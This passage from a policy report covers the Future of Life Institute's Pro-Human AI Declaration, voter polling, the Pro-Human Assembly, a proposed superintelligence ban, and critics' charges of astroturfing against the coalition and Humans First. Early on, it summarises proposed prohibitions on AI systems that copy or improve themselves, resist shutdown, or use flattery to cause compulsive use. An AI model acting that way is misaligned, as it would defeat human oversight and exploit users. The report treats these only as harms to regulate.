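Only one of the 33 principles mentions superintelligence. It repeats the Statement, except that scientists must agree that development "can" be done safely, rather than that it "will" be. The new wording is weaker because a scientist might believe that superintelligence could be built safely with enough time, but still expect the companies developing it to rush and build it unsafely.

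The other principles in that theme may be more useful to a lawmaker. One rules out systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, control weapons of mass destruction or resist shutdown. Many researchers expect superintelligence to come from AI that improves itself, so a rule against such designs would apply earlier, and nobody would have to decide whether a system was already superintelligent. Another requires independent review of highly autonomous systems before development begins, if it isn't obvious that people could control them.

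The signatories made their most detailed promises to bereaved parents. Companies would have to test chatbots, "like drugs", to see whether they increase suicidal thoughts or make mental illness worse. Companies also could not use emotional attachment to exploit children, or build products that use flattery to cause compulsive use.

The signatories agreed to less for workers. FLI warns in the preamble that machines will replace people "in most jobs", but no principle protects a job or stops an employer from automating one. The signatories ask for AI's economic benefits to be "shared broadly" and for democratic support before AI transforms work. These requests are broad enough that both a union and a company planning large layoffs could agree to them.

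The liability principles are more concrete. Developers and the businesses that deploy AI would be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, and people would have enough time to sue over harms that emerge slowly. Executives could face criminal charges for prohibited products aimed at children or for catastrophic harm. An AI system that does the work of a lawyer or a therapist would owe its users the same duties as a human professional.

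The signatories oppose legal personhood for AI systems and also ask companies not to design systems that would "deserve" it, conceding that such a system might be possible. The Declaration does not address China or whether Congress or the states should make the rules.

### What voters thought of the Declaration

In February 2026, before publishing the Declaration, FLI tested its principles with Tavern Research in an online survey of 1,004 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Published accounts of the results conflict because the survey asked two kinds of question. In one, voters chose between opposing statements, and between 69% and 80% chose the Declaration's side, which are the figures Nguyen reports. In the other, voters rated principles one at a time. FLI's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 85% agreed that humans should be able to understand, limit and override AI. Hardin's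 announcement names a different principle as the most popular, at 83%, and puts one with 77% in second place. The poll report is the better source, and it lists several principles that scored higher than 77%.

The 80% figure came from a lopsided choice. Voters could pick human control, protected children, strong privacy and accountable companies, with no stated downsides, or fast progress, few heavy rules and markets deciding what works. Among Trump voters, 73% chose the first option, so its appeal is bipartisan, but nobody had to weigh it against slower growth or losing ground to China.

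Among voters, 69% agreed with the superintelligence prohibition, FLI's central demand, and 9% disagreed. This was the lowest agreement for any single principle in FLI's published results, below off-switches, honesty from companies and protection for children.

### The advertising campaign and the Pro-Human Assembly

FLI launched "Protect What's Human", its advertising campaign of up to $8 million, on February 9, 2026. The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. All five had a Senate election that November, which probably explains the choice better than FLI's description of them as places where people already feel AI's economic impact, since that is true of most states.

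Several hundred people attended FLI's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026. The announced speakers included Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears. Megan Garcia, a bereaved mother who was also on the program, told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that parents would not accept "a bad AI law" in exchange for a good law protecting children online. Any deal that traded preemption for child safety would have to overcome that objection.

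Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. Stan reports that Sanders talked about tens of millions of lost jobs and told the audience, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes." He wanted Trump to use the following week's summit with President Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence. He also called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing" and told AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who favor regulation. Bannon proposed the "quarantine" of China that Curi describes, followed by executive action at home.

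Both plans therefore depended on Trump, who had resisted calls for more oversight. The plans also work against each other. A president could in theory use chip restrictions to push China into a treaty, but Bannon presented isolation as the goal, and a pause that both countries can verify requires them to cooperate.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition launched on the same day with more than 50 member groups. It is separate from the much larger and looser group that signed the Declaration. Aguirre co-founded it with Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty, which announced the launch in *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition's program includes coordinating policy, designing safer and more open AI systems, and working with countries other than the US and China.

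### What politicians did next

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. On September 23, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and was also on the Assembly's program. FLI can't take much credit for the timing, because Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders had already proposed a ban at the start of the month.

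Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill fills several gaps in the Superintelligence Statement. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules, and would stop the most advanced development until those rules existed. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

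Sanders and Casar's ban would also be permanent, whereas the Statement's signatories had asked for one that scientists and the public could eventually lift. Fry would presumably be content with a permanent ban, but Bengio might not be. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules.

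## What do critics say about the coalition, and do their objections hold?

Critics often treat FLI and Humans First as one operation. Joe Allen and Steve Bannon have worked with both, but the two groups have different founders and funding, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

### Vitalik Buterin and the politics of his gift

FLI's biggest donor has become one of its critics. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent half of all their tokens to Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, to attract publicity. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* summarizes his account of what followed. The tokens were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper, and he hurried to sell or give them away before the price collapsed. Half of what he had left went to a medical relief fund for India and half to FLI. He didn't expect FLI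 to get much for its share, because few people were trading the token, but it raised about $500 million. (InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile from a conservative watchdog, puts the gift at $665.8 million, which is presumably what the tokens were worth on paper.)

Buterin said in 2026 that he had supported a different plan, a roadmap FLI had shown him that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work on peace and on how societies reason. FLI has since turned to cultural and political campaigns. He worries that large, well-funded political campaigns produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", even unintentionally. A government might ban open-source AI, for example, or let one approved company take over development. He also thinks such campaigns turn the rest of the world against their organizers. He prefers to fund defensive technology, and has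 recently put about $40 million into research on secure hardware and related systems.

FLI's justification, according to Buterin, is that the situation has changed since 2021 and that somebody has to counter the large AI companies' lobbying money. Anthony Aguirre similarly argues that the government now backs the companies. He told Nguyen that the only real threat to any of these companies is another company. If he is right, secure hardware is not enough, because it won't stop one of them from building a system that nobody can control.

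This explains why FLI went into politics, but it doesn't address what Buterin thinks will go wrong there. FLI's principles oppose concentrated power, which should rule out a single approved company. Open-source AI is a harder case because FLI wants people to be able to switch off powerful systems, and a developer can't switch off copies that thousands of strangers have downloaded. A strict off-switch law could therefore stop anyone from releasing powerful models openly, which is one of the outcomes Buterin fears.

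His complaint about the change of plan is weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page calls his donation "large and unconditional", and an unconditional gift allows the recipient to change direction. Even at its full $8 million, the "Protect What's Human" campaign would cost less than 2% of what FLI raised from the tokens.

Some of the backlash he predicted has happened. The Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Critics of the administration call these attacks a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. FLI probably didn't cause much of the hostility, since companies facing regulation would have fought it anyway.

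### Is it astroturf?

In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of being astroturf, a campaign that looks like a grassroots movement but was created or is funded by an undisclosed interest. He argued that effective altruists, whose donors he describes as Bay Area progressives, needed a group that conservatives wouldn't recognize as theirs. In March 2026 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, shared the essay and called Humans First "a censorship power play". His post, which Elon Musk shared, got more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

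Other conservatives have made a much broader charge. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) cites the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, which counted $5.9 billion of effective altruist money over six years. But that total includes left-of-center politics and general grantmaking, so it doesn't show how much went to AI campaigns. In October, Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026), in the conservative Stanford Review, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. But premeditation is normal in politics, and a campaign becomes astroturf when its organizers hide who they are or who is paying them.

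On that test, Schachtel has a reasonable case against Humans First. He reports that the two people who incorporated it, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, worked at the Center for AI Safety and that the group's website did not mention them. He also says the Center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner reports that Humans First's early funding came from Open Philanthropy. Jeremy Ornstein, an organizer of the group, told NBC News that the Center had incubated it and lent it money, which the group would repay from donations. The Examiner's and Ornstein's accounts could both be true if Open Philanthropy's money passed through the Center.

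The people involved deny that anyone was using them. Allen said he had not been "head-hunted and stooged". The Center said that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, "the better". Amy Kremer, the Trump ally who now chairs Humans First, said Moskovitz had not given to the Center for several years and that her group had taken no money from him. If true, her account would rule out a direct gift, but not a loan from an organization he had once funded.

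Humans First probably was astroturf at the beginning, because staff of a donor-funded nonprofit built it and presented it as a movement of everyday people, though its organizers told reporters about the Center when asked. Its supporters' opinions could still be real. Schachtel conceded that Bannon's and Glenn Beck's doubts about AI might be genuine, and wrote that the organizers had "harvested" these views rather than created them.

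The charge fits FLI badly. Schachtel calls it "EA-funded" but gives no figures. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk. Together these equal about 0.5% of what FLI raised from Buterin's tokens. InfluenceWatch also lists Founders Pledge, an effective altruist group, but gives no amount. It reports that FLI's income in 2023 was only $624,714, nearly all of it from one person, and that Buterin's gift covered the rest of its costs. FLI says it again did little fundraising in 2025 and drew on its reserves. Buterin's money pays for most of what FLI does, but he publicly opposes its political campaigning, so he is very unlikely to be secretly directing it.

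FLI's endowment creates its own problem, because FLI barely needs new donors and outsiders therefore have little power to make it change course, as Buterin has found. FLI also pays some of the people and groups who argue for its side. Besides its grants to religious groups, it has funded 30 projects that make AI safety content and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Viewers who don't know about a grant could easily mistake the content for spontaneous concern.

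OpenAI suspected a different funder, Musk. In 2025, during its legal fight with him, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). FLI was one of them, and OpenAI asked about its funding. The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation. OpenAI had some reason to ask FLI, since Musk paid for its first research grants, as FLI discloses on its website. But FLI's recent income is too small for Musk, or anyone else, to be financing its campaigns with new gifts. By March 2026, Musk was promoting an essay that attacked FLI. A jury later threw out his lawsuit, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

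Industry-backed political groups also say that AI safety advocates want rules that would favor Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, were early investors. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, also worries about closeness to AI companies but draws the opposite conclusion from Sacks, and argues that humanists should lead the opposition because effective altruists won't stop the industry. FLI is already close to that position. It kept every AI company out of the New Orleans meeting, and a ban on superintelligence would apply to Anthropic as much as to its rivals.

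### Bannon, Blackburn and the left

Progressive critics also ask who gains power from these alliances. Spitfire News, an independent news site, attended a Humans First town hall at a Manhattan church in March 2026. The audience seemed mostly liberal, and nearly everyone raised a hand when asked about mass surveillance. Yet Humans First was campaigning in Florida for Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which would require a parent's permission for a child to have a companion chatbot account. To comply, companies would probably have to check every user's age, which could mean asking adults to upload identity documents. Hackers have already stolen such data from tens of thousands of people.

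One organizer also praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's AI framework. Blackburn is a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, and Spitfire News reports that she "heavily insinuated" that the bill's real purpose was to limit what children can read about LGBTQ people online. Democrats' votes help such bills pass, but officials like DeSantis and Trump's appointees would decide how to enforce them.

Spitfire News was writing about Humans First, but FLI has also worked with Blackburn, DeSantis and Bannon. Bannon went to jail for refusing to testify about the attempt to overturn the 2020 election.

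Randi Weingarten has the best reply from the left. She argues that lawmakers get nervous when opponents make the same demand. She also told Nguyen that the Declaration is the mission statement of a "key demanding coalition". If the government won't put humanity at the center of AI, she said, people have to force it to, and "you start with a statement of principles."

This is a good argument for signing a statement with Bannon, but not for supporting every bill he or Blackburn likes, because the people who get a law passed usually don't get to enforce it. Much depends on whom the law regulates. Users don't have to show identification when a company tests its chatbot before release, but age checks affect every user. If a law forbids "harm" to minors without defining it, a hostile attorney general could take action against a company whose chatbot answers a teenager's questions about being gay.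 Progressives can support testing and still oppose age checks and vague definitions, because the Declaration commits them only to its spirit.

The alliance probably makes Bannon more respectable to people on the left. Whether it gives him new power is less clear, since he already had a large audience and, in the moratorium fight, the attention of senators.

Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going to rival AI camps has polarized the field. In her view, policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while the effects of AI on civil rights need more attention. FLI's alliance with the populist right may make AI safety less partisan, but FLI also adds to the spending she criticizes.

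### Doubts within AI safety

In September 2025, speakers at the National Conservatism conference in Washington attacked AI, saying that it takes jobs, damages family life and insults God through transhumanism. People who work on AI safety then argued online about whether to ally with them.

One skeptic reviewed the conservatives' complaints and thought almost none of them concerned AI safety. Conservatives who want to shield workers and families from AI products may not mind if companies keep developing more powerful systems. These conservatives could decide a single close campaign, such as the moratorium fight, but nationalists who want the US to leave the United Nations won't press for joint controls with China on computing power. Another participant thought this part of the right valued loyalty to its leader above all else and would lose interest if chatbots took its side in the culture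 war. That participant trusted religious leaders more because they would treat human dignity as a core principle.

Supporters replied that allies don't have to agree about everything. They argued that if conservatives want companies to stop building AGI, their reasons don't much matter, and other people can do the technical research.

Later events gave both sides some support. In May 2026 Bannon, despite his loyalty to Trump, demanded government approval for the most powerful models, while the prevailing view in the White House, Curi reported, was that light regulation would win the AI race. But in September he proposed cutting China off rather than negotiating with it, as the skeptics had expected nationalists to do.

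The other worry is that the risk of extinction will be overlooked among the concerns that the Seismic Foundation found matter more to the public. A politician who wants the coalition's approval could pass a law on children's chatbots without addressing extinction.

Seismic's finding is about priorities, though, and people can support a policy that isn't their priority. Most voters in FLI's own poll on the Declaration agreed with prohibiting superintelligence. Somebody who worries mostly about losing a job may still want that prohibition but not base a vote on it or call a senator about it.

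Some groups have had success with a blunter message. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about extinction, got about 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for one paid collaboration. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade, told a gathering of content creators that strangers in bars want to hear more when he tells them, "I think we might all die." These two examples are not much evidence, but they suggest that FLI could talk about extinction more often without losing its audience.

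Some people in AI safety would prefer conservatives and progressives to campaign separately, each in their own terms, and to support one another without coordinating. Humans First began by trying to get them to campaign together.

### Can such an alliance last?

Humans First brought people from the left and right into one organization. Ornstein had organized for the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump. Alexander McCoy, who led the liberal wing, had helped organize events for Kamala Harris. Kremer, who led the conservative wing, had co-founded Women for Trump and helped organize the rally of January 6, 2021. Allen left Bannon's *War Room* to help start the group. Humans First held nine town halls in March 2026, beginning in Florida, and asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their major investors.

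One month after the Manhattan meeting, which drew about 75 people, Humans First announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner that the original version was a great idea in theory, but that left and right "operate in completely different ways" and don't even share a vocabulary. Sacks's attack probably also made it harder for them to work together, because it gave Trump voters a reason to distrust a group that included Harris organizers, though Kremer did not mention this as a cause.

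On May 15, a new group called Humans First sent Trump a letter signed by more than 60 people, including Bannon and about three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The signatories wanted the government to test the most powerful models and approve them before companies could deploy them. They compared AI with nuclear material and aircraft, which already face such controls. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists FLI's Jason Van Beek as a signatory. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that had signed the Declaration, also signed the letter.

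So the cooperation continued after the joint organization ended. FLI's lobbyist could support a conservative demand close to FLI's own, and Weingarten and other progressives did not have to sign a letter praising Trump's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership".

The signatories got much less than they asked for. On June 2 the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* reports that the administration dropped early ideas for mandatory checks and instead asked companies to let officials examine new models 30 days before release. The letter may have had little influence on the order, because the White House was already considering stronger rules when the letter arrived. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the arrangement "not-so 'voluntary'" because the government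 could threaten companies with export controls. That gives officials a lot of discretion over who may use a powerful model, which resembles what Buterin fears.

Humans First has kept some ties to the left. Schmad (2026) reports in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* that in July the group recruited Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for nationwide protests against data centers. Schmad presents this as a hidden network, but Kremer may simply find progressives easier to work with when they belong to other organizations. In October the group published an "America First AI Policy", which includes export controls and visa restrictions, according to Gold (2026) in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. Few progressives would support the visa restrictions.

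FLI's alliance avoids the problem Kremer described, because its partners keep their own leaders, staff and vocabulary. Months after publication, the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* still lists Bannon and Susan Rice, along with more than 900 other people and 313 organizations. But staying on a list takes no effort, so it is weak evidence of what the signatories would do if they had to choose between the alliance and their own party. The newer Pro-Human AI Coalition asks more of its member groups, which are supposed to coordinate on policy and will have to settle questions the Declaration left open, such as what to do about China.
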